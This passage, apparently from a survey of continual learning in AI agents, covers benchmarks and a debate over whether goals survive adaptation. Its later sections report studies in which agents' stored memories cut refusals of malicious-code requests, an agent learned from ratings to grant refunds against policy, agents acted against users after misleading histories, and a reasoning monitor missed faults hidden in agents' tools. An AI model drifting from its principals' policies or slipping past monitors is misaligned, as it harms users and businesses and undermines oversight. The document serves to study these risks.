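After question 20, the researchers change the database. They rename one table and provide a replacement, split some dates into years and months, and add a column of current electronics prices while leaving the old column in place. If the agent uses a name that no longer exists, it gets a clear error message. But the old price query still runs and returns an outdated price that looks normal, so the agent has to infer from a rejected answer that something has changed. It also has to keep the notes that are still true, such as the name of the electronics reviews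 table, or it would have to explore the database from the beginning.

Asawa and colleagues report that systems commonly keep early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers are wrong. The news-forecasting agents in *FutureSim* similarly kept poor forecasts despite seeing their negative scores. Adding more memory does not fix this, because the note about the old price column is still stored.

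Systems can also revise their conclusions too readily. In the sales domain, an agent scored 0.945, concluded that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and submitted an almost flat forecast of about 228 a year. When the score fell to 0.936, it concluded that this forecast was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. One score covers 75 forecasts, so a small drop is weak evidence about any one of them, but the agent gave the latest score more weight than all its earlier evidence about the New York market.

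Researchers describe this as a conflict between two properties of a learner: its stability, or how well it keeps old lessons, and its plasticity, or how well it takes in new ones. Asawa and colleagues measure both by dividing each sequence into stages, such as the questions before and after the database change. On the first task of a new stage, a system has only older experience to rely on, so they count the gain there as stability. They count the gain on all later tasks of a stage as plasticity. With *f* as the share of first tasks,

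normalised gain = [*f* × (average gain on first tasks) + (1 − *f*) × (average gain on later tasks)] / (maximum − average stateless score)

By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system. Claude Code and the full history scored highest on plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with the full history had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

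Stability and plasticity are not on the same scale, though. Only two of the 40 database questions come first in a stage, and no system has any experience at question 1. Suppose that experience adds 0.3 on every other question and the room for improvement is 0.6. Stability is then 0.05 × 0.15 / 0.6, or about 1%, and plasticity is 0.95 × 0.3 / 0.6, or about 48%, even though experience helps equally before and after the change. The split can therefore show that one system is more stable than another, but not that a system is more plastic than stable.

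The classification of individual failures is also debatable. At the 15th disease study, one agent had notes on relevant traits from earlier studies, but it treated the definitions of 28 patient groups as belonging to another study and gave all 28 the same survival estimates. Asawa and colleagues call this a failure of plasticity, but one could equally call it a failure to reuse old lessons.

Only some of the domains provide evidence on real drift. In radio monitoring, the disease studies and sales forecasting, the hidden structure stays the same and the system sees different parts of it. The database and the poker opponents do change. One opponent who calls every bet plays hands 1 to 20 and returns for hands 51 to 60, much as a shop might go back to its old refund window. A good learner has to stop applying a lesson without forgetting it. The low poker gains are not a clean measure of this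 ability, since most systems also learned little about opponents who stayed the same for dozens of hands.

### Results for newer models

The models in Continual Learning Bench came out between December 2025 and April 2026. In late November, the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, none based on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. All twelve had frozen weights, so the results don't show how well test-time training or continual fine-tuning would work. Asawa favours methods that update weights and suggests training models from the start to learn after deployment, but presents this as a hypothesis.

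Anthropic reported one relevant comparison when it released Fable 5 in June. The model played Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game, with and without files for keeping notes. The files improved its performance three times as much as they improved that of Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that a stronger model can make better use of notes, but Anthropic gave no absolute scores, so the improvements could have been three points against one or thirty against ten. The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 list dozens of capability tests, but none for learning over a sequence of tasks.

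*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides fuller evidence on other recent models. Agents worked through series of three to five machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind noisy data, with 30 minutes for each problem. The problems in a series shared a useful structure but needed different solutions. Stateful agents kept their session and files throughout a series, while stateless agents started each problem in a clean workspace.

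The researchers compared the final solutions, the first valid solutions, and the average score of the best solution so far over the 30 minutes. Suppose both agents end with a score of 80, but the stateful agent reaches it after 6 minutes and the stateless agent after 12, and neither has a valid solution before then. Their averages are 80 × 24/30 = 64 and 80 × 18/30 = 48. The stateful agent is 16 points ahead on this measure, even though the final scores are equal.

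The table gives the stateful score minus the stateless score, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, without dividing by the room for improvement:

| Model | Final solution | First solution | Average over the 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8 | −1.0 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 |

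Experience gave every agent an early lead, but most of the stateless agents caught up. Averaged over the five agents, the lead was 24 points after a quarter of the time and 1.2 points at the deadline. When the researchers measured time from each run's first valid solution and subtracted that solution's quality, the advantage disappeared for every agent. Experience apparently helped the agents start such problems but not improve a solution once they had one.

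Only Sonnet 4.6's final solutions improved considerably with experience, and a few problems account for much of that gain, since the median gain was 1.3 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had less room to improve because they already scored about 80 without experience, compared with 70 for Sonnet 4.6. Some of the data contained noise that no method could predict, so 80 may be closer to the practical limit than it looks. The slightly negative results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are best read as zero, since the gain varied by up to 0.75 points across three repetitions with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other agents had only one pair of runs each.

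A further experiment tested whether the content of the experience mattered. Every agent started each problem in a fresh session, and some received cards summarising agents' earlier experiments, from either the same series or an unrelated one. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final solutions about as much as relevant ones. Part of the benefit may come from general working habits, or just from having a worked record to look at. Some relevant cards did harm, including very specific ones that kept Sonnet using a weaker type of model. The experiment covered only one series, on energy data, so it cannot establish how often this happens.

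Qin and colleagues also cite *AgentCL*, a test by Shu and colleagues with controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks, to support the point that retained experience doesn't always help. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models and three harnesses and found that models differ widely in how they use the same harness and memory. That makes it less surprising that notes helped Fable 5 in a card game while a continuous session did little for Opus 5's final solutions. It also means a team that switches to a new model can't assume its old notes will be equally useful.

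### Five-level assignments in the Continual Learning Exam

The Continual Learning Exam, from October 2026, is the longest of these tests. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupational roles. Each task is a ladder of five assignments, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. In one ladder, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of a computer chip's design. It first lists the bug fixes that affect the team's chips, later adapts those fixes to the old design, and finally writes a notice for customers. The agents have frozen weights but keep their notes and saved procedures across all 120 ladders.

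The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%). In this run, agents that failed a level were told which category of requirement they had missed and could submit once more. With a single submission and no feedback, the system passed 42.2% of the levels. Across all 17 configurations, the median improvement from feedback and one revision was 5.3 percentage points.

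The ladder structure makes these results look worse than they are, because every level that an agent never reaches counts as failed. Opus 5 reached 378 levels and passed 286, or 76%, even though passing a level required satisfying every item on a checklist that averaged 27 items. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each level would complete all five about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), which is almost exactly Opus 5's rate. The low number of completed ladders is therefore what one would expect from a fairly competent agent that makes occasional mistakes, whether or not it learns.

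*Continual Learning Exam* does not include a run without memory, so its completion rates reflect both an agent's existing skill and what it learned. The 5.3-point difference combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt, which can succeed by luck. Because both runs kept their memory, the difference is not a gain as Continual Learning Bench defines the term. The CLE Team acknowledges that measuring the value of knowledge retained across ladders would require a matched run that resets the agent before each ladder.

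In the runs with feedback, the median pass rate among ladders that reached a given level rose from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5. A ladder reaches level 5 only if the agent has passed the first four levels, so the later figures come from the ladders that suit the agent best. Learning from experience may also have raised the pass rate, but the CLE Team cannot separate the two effects.

The comparisons between harnesses are more informative because the models stay the same. In the runs with feedback, the six models tested with both harnesses passed an average of 28.2% of levels with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. The choice of harness clearly matters, although the two differ in more than their memory. Newer models were not always better. With Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7% of levels, while its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, passed 33.7%.

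### Why near-perfect scores on new games do not contradict this

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while the best gain on Continual Learning Bench was 25%. The figures differ so much partly because they come from different generations of models. When the models tested on Continual Learning Bench were new, the best ARC-AGI-3 score was 0.5%. Astra might do much better than they did on the database and poker tasks, so their results don't establish a limit on current models.

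ARC-AGI-3 games also involve different work from the database task and the disease studies. Later levels of a game introduce new mechanics, but these build on the earlier ones, so what a player has learned stays useful. The player can also tell when a level is complete. By contrast, the database changes after question 20 in a way that contradicts what was true of it earlier, and the disease studies never give the agent a score. An agent that is excellent at discovering new rules may still be poor at noticing that an old rule no longer holds.

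Finally, a game score and a gain measure different things. A model that can work out any level in a few moves gets a high game score even if its experience of earlier levels adds little. A very strong model might also find its way around the database so quickly that notes would hardly save it any queries. Its score would be high and its gain small, but the small gain would not be a problem. Quick discovery can replace memory only when the current task contains the necessary evidence. Even a highly skilled model can't detect a silent transmitter from a single scan or work out from today's conversation what a supervisor decided last month.

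## Rare, delayed and unverifiable outcomes

Selection can act on outcomes that no single participant could interpret. Suppose a gene variant gives animals 1% more surviving offspring. An animal that raises five young can't tell from its own life whether the variant helps, but in a large population the ratio of the variant to its rival grows by 1% per generation, rising from 1:99 to 99:1 in about 920 generations. Similarly, an insurer that charges too little for flood cover may do well for twenty years and go bankrupt in the twenty-first, leaving the market to more cautious rivals, whether or not they understood why caution was right. A developer that compares two versions of a model over millions of conversations can also detect a difference that isn't visible in any single conversation.

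All of these processes need many diverse participants and usually take a long time. A system that adapts during use can learn only from the outcomes it receives, and some outcomes arrive late, rarely or never.

### Feedback that comes at once, late or never

Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed reinforcement learning systems should never stop learning, but they limit the claim to what they call measurable deployment. In such a deployment, the agent is too limited to find the best possible policy, and it still receives a reward signal after release. The definition excludes a draughts program that has solved the game, because it has nothing left to learn, and any system that gets no reward signal after release.

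They identify four sources of change after release. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. Conditions outside its control, such as seasons, markets and machine wear, also change. People may change the agent's goals. Finally, situations arise that training never contained, including "black swans", rare and very harmful events that an agent may treat as impossible. A change of goals is unusual because it also affects the feedback. If the shop's owner stops caring about ratings and wants fewer returned goods, the old ratings are still accurate but no longer measure what the owner wants.

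Cursor Tab, which suggests code while programmers type, is a good example of a deployment with measurable outcomes. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers update the model every 1.5 to 2 hours based on which suggestions people accept. The updated system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and dismissed far fewer.

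Most work gives slower or poorer feedback than this:

| Feedback | Examples | What the system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate and checkable | Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion; whether an order lookup works | Which actions succeed, often within hours |
| Delayed but measurable | Whether recommended boots last for their two-year guarantee; whether a borrower repays | The same, but about conditions that may have passed |
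| Never settled | Whether a customer who left would have stayed after a different answer; whether a rejected borrower would have repaid | Only what a substitute for the outcome can teach |

A single action can have outcomes of all three kinds. The programmer accepts a suggestion immediately, a bug in it may appear months later, and nobody finds out whether the programmer would have written something better alone. A system that learns only from acceptance will learn to write code that looks right. Immediate feedback also varies in how much information it carries, and the banking agents described earlier learned more from corrections than from verdicts alone.

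An agent can sometimes learn before a delayed outcome arrives. Suppose 5% of boots fail within two years, but the rate is 40% among boots that come back with a loose sole in the first six months. A loose sole then raises the forecast for that pair from 5% to 40%, and the assistant can treat the rise as evidence against its recommendation at least 18 months before the two years are up. Behdin and colleagues mention this kind of learning, in which an agent learns from differences in value between the situations it passes through. It works here only if enough earlier boots have completed their two years to establish the 40% rate, and if new boots wear out in the same way.

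Behdin and colleagues concede that a system has nothing to learn from when there is no reward, and that a faulty sensor can corrupt the signal. They criticize the many companies that have reliable feedback but still leave their systems fixed. This criticism is fair for a ride-hailing or code-completion service, but it doesn't apply to jobs in the last row of the table.

### Failures that happen once in a thousand tasks

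Some failures are easy to recognise but seldom occur. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on each task, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This reaches 95% at about 3,000 tasks. One agent that does ten tasks a day needs about 300 days to do that many. A thousand copies that pool their experience do 10,000 tasks a day, so they need about seven hours. Cursor Tab receives 3,000 requests in less than a second.

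A developer who has seen the failure once still can't tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose the repair halves the failure rate to 1 in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the developer needs about 47,000 tasks with each version. The thousand copies can do these in nine or ten days, while the single agent would take about 26 years. Pooling therefore helps a great deal when failures show up immediately.

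Pooling results across copies does not shorten the wait for an outcome that takes two years to appear, however. In that time, a thousand copies doing ten tasks a day each would complete 7.3 million tasks. If one task in 1,000 contained a mistake whose effects took two years to appear, the copies would make it about 7,300 times before anyone saw the first consequence. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the lesson might not apply to its successor.

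The arithmetic also assumes that copies fail independently, which copies of one model often don't. Suppose all thousand copies fail when a payment network goes down, and only then, which happens on one day in 1,000. After 300 days, the copies have done three million tasks, but those tasks cover only 300 days of network conditions. The chance that the failure has occurred is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, the same as for a single copy.

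Copies may also fail to recognise the same mistakes. If every copy misreads the shop's rule on gifts and reports only the mistakes it recognises, the pooled record will contain none of the resulting mistakes, however large it grows. Natural selection avoids some of this problem because organisms differ. A developer could also run several different models side by side to reduce it, although models trained on similar text may still make similar errors.

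### Simulators and reviewers in place of outcomes

A simulator can make rare events common. If it produces a network failure in one run out of ten, 29 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. But simulation helps least with black swans, because a designer has to think of an event before building it into the simulator.

Simulators also get ordinary details wrong. Behdin and colleagues list friction, mass, lighting, sensor delays and wear among the reasons robots trained in simulation often fail in the real world. Better methods need far less real experience. One robot learned to grasp objects from 5,000 real samples instead of 580,000, but it still needed those 5,000, and it stops learning once it is in use.

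When nobody can simulate or measure the outcome, developers can ask experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies how well this works for AI safety research proposals. Much of this research concerns the risks of future systems, so there is no result to check a judgement against. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten people with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

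Before the discussions, the experts' preferences between two proposals agreed only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing coins. After the discussions, agreement with people from the other pair was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. If two reviewers are each right with probability *q* and make independent errors, they agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Agreement of 53% then implies a *q* of about 0.62, and agreement of 68% implies a *q* of 0.8. By this estimate, even the first impressions contained some information, and a system could learn from enough of them. But reviewers who work in the same field may make the same mistakes, which would raise their agreement without improving their accuracy.

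More evidence would resolve only some of the disputes in the recorded discussions. In 23% of disagreements, the experts had different expectations about facts that an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they disagreed about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty, which no experiment can settle.

### Models as judges of research proposals

The most readily available substitute for an outcome is the model's own judgement, but majority-vote training has already shown that relying on it can reinforce a common mistake. *TASTE* tests this judgement on 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one confident expert had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other experts' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the first expert 60% of the time. The other 18, including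 later releases such as Claude Opus 5, all scored within the range expected from guessing.

A score of 60% is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because if 19 models each tossed a coin for every pair, the luckiest would score about 60% on average. Two other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions.

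Those figures imply that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, even when instructed not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on these pairs improved by 17 percentage points. So part of the gap comes from a specific bias that developers may be able to correct.

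In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that the experts, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements with each other. One of the researchers agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of experts after a discussion. Another commenter estimated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The labels are also opinions, so a model that saw a flaw all the experts had missed would lose points for it.

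Developers can avoid some of these problems by choosing tasks whose results can be scored. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that worked on ten measurable failures. The company regards the results as early positive signals but warns that such evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in real use. Agents can learn from a score, but someone still has to judge whether it measures the right thing.

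### Prediction instead of trial and error

People avoid many failures they have never seen. An engineer can calculate that a beam is too thin without watching it break. A model with enough knowledge might likewise need to observe few outcomes itself, because it could reason from what others have learned.

Machine-learning research provides the best evidence for this reply. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs and had five models predict how each would affect the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time. The *R*² between its predictions and the results was 0.49, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Under a simple statistical model, trying only the idea Claude ranked highest would bring √0.49,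 or 70%, of the gain from the best idea.

All five models underestimated large changes, and Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 60% of their true size. A system that underestimates large effects in the same way elsewhere would be unreliable for predicting rare disasters. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help researchers choose which experiments to run but cannot yet replace the experiments.

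Some of this skill comes from studying past outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on earlier results raised a small model's accuracy at picking the better of two ideas from 20% to 77%. A coin toss would get 50%, so the improvement over guessing is 27 points, and the starting score probably reflects more than a lack of knowledge. Even so, the model learned from trials that other people had run, which is the point the reply depends on.

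Good judgement also saves trials when a model designs a whole series of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems and had a separate model write the code. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best expert to reach the same score. The strongest experts were still better at interpreting noisy results. They measured how much a score varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

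Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the score on four of the problems. Relative to the experts, who had the score, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. Both models built their own tests to make up for the missing score. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly.

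Some developers also train on predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes a method by Yang and colleagues that rewards a research agent based on a model's predictions of its experiments' results, instead of running the experiments. This makes feedback fast and cheap, but the agent can learn the predictor's mistakes as if they were facts.

To replace trials safely, a system must also be able to identify which of its predictions are reliable. *SciPredict* (2026) compared models with human experts at predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and some models were right slightly more often. But the experts were right 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable, so they could have skipped many of the predictable experiments and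 run the others. The models were much worse at identifying which results they could predict, so they could not have reliably chosen which experiments to skip.

All these studies needed known results to score the predictions. They support using reasoning to reduce the number of trials where trials are eventually possible, but they provide little evidence about using it for questions that no result will settle.

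## Whether goals and safeguards survive adaptation

An assistant can become very good at a changed job while drifting from what its owner wants. In the refund example from the first section, the assistant learned from customers' ratings, and its ratings rose as it broke the shop's policy. Some safety researchers expect this drift because experience corrects mistakes about facts more reliably than changes of goal. Others think this argument relies too much on the example of human evolution. Since 2025, experiments have measured how agents' behavior changes as they learn.

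### Why goals may get less correction than skills

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed this asymmetry in 2022. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews the debate that followed. A system with a false belief makes predictions that fail, and a learning procedure can use those failures to correct the belief. Suppose the shop's assistant tries to look up orders by customer name, but the software requires an order number. The lookup returns an error, so the assistant tries something else.

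Suppose the assistant's goal is either to grant the refunds that the policy allows or to please the customer. If every customer in training asks within the refund window, both goals lead to the same actions and earn the same score, so training cannot favour one over the other. They lead to different actions when a customer asks on day 40, after the window has closed. An assistant that aims to please correctly predicts that a refund will please this customer, and grants it. Because its prediction was accurate, nothing corrects the assistant unless someone compares the refund with the policy.

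The asymmetry therefore depends on what the feedback measures, and it is weaker where feedback covers conduct. For example, the agent that Fallah and colleagues trained learned to obey its rules far more often because the automatic checker measured obedience.

### Byrnes on open-ended learning

Nate Soares uses "sharp left turn" to describe a moment when an AI's abilities begin to generalise very widely but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the intended goals, does not. Byrnes connects it with learning that produces new ideas, selects the good ones and keeps building on them, which continually changes the learner's concepts and options. On this view, skills carry over because the same methods of inquiry work in any orderly world. Motives have no similar support, since no experiment shows whether an outcome is good.

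Byrnes considers natural selection a poor analogy for AI training and instead tells a story about a designer called Ev, who stands for AI developers. Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago with a brain that learns and innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar. Ev tests them in the Africa of that time, as developers test a system before release. The drives lead to behaviour that spreads their genes, and Ev leaves. When Ev returns in 2025, people have the same drives but also have ice cream, video games and contraception. They never wanted to spread their genes as such, and their inventions gave them other ways to satisfy their drives. Some even take medicine to weaken their hunger.

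Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans still have children and have not died out. Byrnes answers that this depends on what Ev wanted, which the story leaves open. The story does show how a designer could choose every drive for a sensible reason and still be surprised by the result.

The opposite view, which Byrnes attributes to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, is that alignment generalises further than ability, because people usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a dangerous virus can still oppose making one, and an AI could likewise learn human preferences about things nobody can do yet. Byrnes agrees that a robust motive to be helpful would guide an AI through many new situations, but doubts it would stay robust while the AI kept revising its concepts.

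*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (Subramani and Arike, 2026) describes one way a model's goals might change. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and might rank one above the others. An agent that saves this ranking will apply it again, and agents with a shared memory will pass it on. Subramani and Arike expect some such changes to be desirable. They offer no experiment, so this remains a hypothesis.

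Developers can also watch their systems and intervene, which Ev could not do. Byrnes takes this seriously but expects people to play a smaller part once AI can run the whole cycle of discovery alone. When Byrnes wrote, no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. AI systems have since proved several, but mathematics has software that can verify proofs, and Byrnes is mainly concerned with fields that have no such checker. He leans towards pessimism but does not claim to be certain. He also thinks that good behaviour in models from before the transition to autonomous discovery cannot settle what happens afterwards, which makes his prediction hard to test in advance.

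### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human capabilities leapt because culture began to preserve what people learned, and that AI development has no equivalent cause for such a leap. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Before culture, almost everything it had learned was lost at death, and only a slight change in the species' genes remained. If culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of this learning, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as it did through genes. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training the model itself, so they have no comparable untapped source of progress.

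Pope argues separately that the gap between human desires and genetic fitness is not an example of a trained system losing its goals in use. Each brain learns from scratch in modern surroundings, so a modern person is the result of a new training run rather than an ancestral human moved to a new environment. Natural selection also never corrects what an individual is learning, whereas developers shape an AI's behaviour directly.

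Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, partly over what counts as evidence. The human leap is evidence of a general tendency towards such leaps only if it would have been less likely without that tendency. Pope thinks the loss of knowledge at death made a leap almost certain with or without the tendency, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change. Mowshowitz replies that if civilisation had developed gradually, and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, researchers would surely have found that reassuring. Pope answers that such a world is nearly impossible, given how he thinks learning works.

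Pope's point about separate training runs is less reassuring for a system that keeps learning than for a frozen one, because the learning system is in a new training run. Its data comes from its work, and no developer has selected that data for safety. Mowshowitz similarly objects that if goals depend on the details of the data and the conditions of training, new data and conditions are a reason for concern.

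Pope concedes part of this. He considers AI systems that refine their own training data the riskier route to rapid progress, because feedback loops could lead them away from human values. He still thinks the risk is manageable, since training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. He also tells Mowshowitz that when a model trains on whatever a scoring system prefers, in most fields the scores eventually stop reflecting real quality. The two are closer here than elsewhere in their exchange, as Mowshowitz expects the scorer's flaws to pass into the model and grow with each round.

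Pope also argues that researchers can study online learning in current systems. Mowshowitz objects that this assumes the results will hold for much stronger systems. Later experiments cannot settle that objection, but they test whether ordinary learning leaves a system's conduct unchanged.

### Memories of harmless work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B repair software for three rounds and summarise its strategies. The model's weights stayed fixed. They then gave the agent 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the summaries in its input. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so with the summaries the agent neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of cases.

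When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9%, which recovered a little over a quarter of the loss.

A longer input might have distracted the model, whatever the summaries contained. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this possibility. Their agents gathered memories from harmless tasks only, and then received harmful ones. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful tasks in a web browser:

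| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories was responsible, since length alone made little difference. In a related experiment with a fixed memory, the rate rose for all seven models on all three tests, though sometimes by only about two points. Zhao and colleagues explain that memories of successful work include examples of how to proceed but none of when to stop. This fits Pope's rule about similar situations, but the rule is less reassuring than it sounds because a harmful task can look much like a harmless one.

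Part of the increase in unsafe behavior came from a gain in skill. In up to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model and test, the agent had mainly learned from its memories to format its output correctly, which let it finish tasks it had previously failed. This makes the agent more dangerous, but its tendency to attempt harm may not have changed.

Memories can also make an agent behave more safely. When Zhao and colleagues added records of the agent refusing harmful tasks to its memory, the rise in harmful actions largely disappeared. But the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too readily.

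Ratings can also teach an agent the wrong goal. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. None of the seven models tested acted against the interests of the user or the business without the history, but with it they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. Because the researchers chose the histories, the results show how easily such records can mislead a model, but not how often they would arise in use.

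A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service addresses that question more directly. The agent's conduct was stable at first and collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with ratings. The case is almost identical to the shop example, but it comes from one simulation with only ten test questions at each check.

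### A paired comparison with newer models

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical assistants that could not. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the main result, the assistants that could revise themselves failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests. The fixed assistants failed none, because the researchers had selected tests that those assistants would pass.

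Across all the tests that the search generated, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the unchanging agents failed 833 (24.3%). This comparison is fairer, but it may still overstate the effect because the search targeted failures by the learning agent. Only the learning agent failed in 514 attempts, and only the unchanging one failed in 242. Learning may have improved conduct in some of those 242, but agents also vary from run to run.

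On the 720 selected tests, the learning agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others. The lessons these agents learned were often useful in the original setting but harmful elsewhere. For instance, one agent made a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default.

### Training on one kind of task

Weight updates can have similar side effects. Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model writes its own coding problems, solves them and checks the answers by running the code. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, yet every model gave more unsafe answers on general safety tests after training. When the researchers repeated the training with two of the models, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Several of the models studied were base models, which have had little safety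 training to lose, but Llama 3.1 70B Instruct also became less safe after training on model-generated planning tasks.

A short course of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Shao and colleagues distinguish these results from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. In that work, models fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming.

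A system's behavior can also change when neither its weights nor its memories do. Shao and colleagues used a program to improve the procedure Qwen2.5-72B used to solve ordinary coding problems. The improved procedure made three attempts and chose the best. On requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the model refused independently on each attempt at the old rate, and the procedure chose any answer over a refusal, the new rate would be 0.363³, or about 4.8%. This is only a rough account, because attempts at the same request are not independent, but it suggests that the model's own tendency to refuse may not have changed.

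### Inspecting, testing and undoing a change

The four routes differ in how easily people can find such a change and remove it:

| Route | Can people read the change? | Can they test it before use? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Yes | Seldom, because it takes effect at once | Yes, it ends with the conversation |
| Retrieval and stored notes | Yes, though saved code takes more work | Yes, if the harness holds new notes back | Yes, by deleting the note and anything based on it |
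| Test-time training | No | Seldom, because each update serves one problem | Yes, by deleting the adapter |
| Continual fine-tuning | No | Yes, before each release | Yes, by restoring saved weights |

Subramani and Arike consider the risks much greater when updates are unreadable and can move a system arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested, so they favour text. But people can read a change without recognising its effects. The three-attempt procedure looked harmless, and so would most of the memories in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

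Das and colleagues also built a monitor that checked Kimi K2.5's reasoning for signs of trouble. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten harmful outputs when the agent had revised its instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when it had revised its tools, because the fault could lie in the tool's code while the reasoning looked normal.

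Notes can also change gradually as an agent summarises its own summaries. "Prefers email" might become "refuses phone calls" after a few rounds. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring this drift as the distance between vectors of the current memory and a trusted original record. This should catch large distortions, but like a similarity search, it could easily miss a change from "14 days" to "30 days".

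Tests of a frozen model remain valid while it stays frozen, but they may not if the model learns after deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of an imaginary programming assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months, after which the results no longer describe the current system. The tests can be repeated, but Subramani and Arike doubt that developers could realistically reproduce months of accumulated memory before release.

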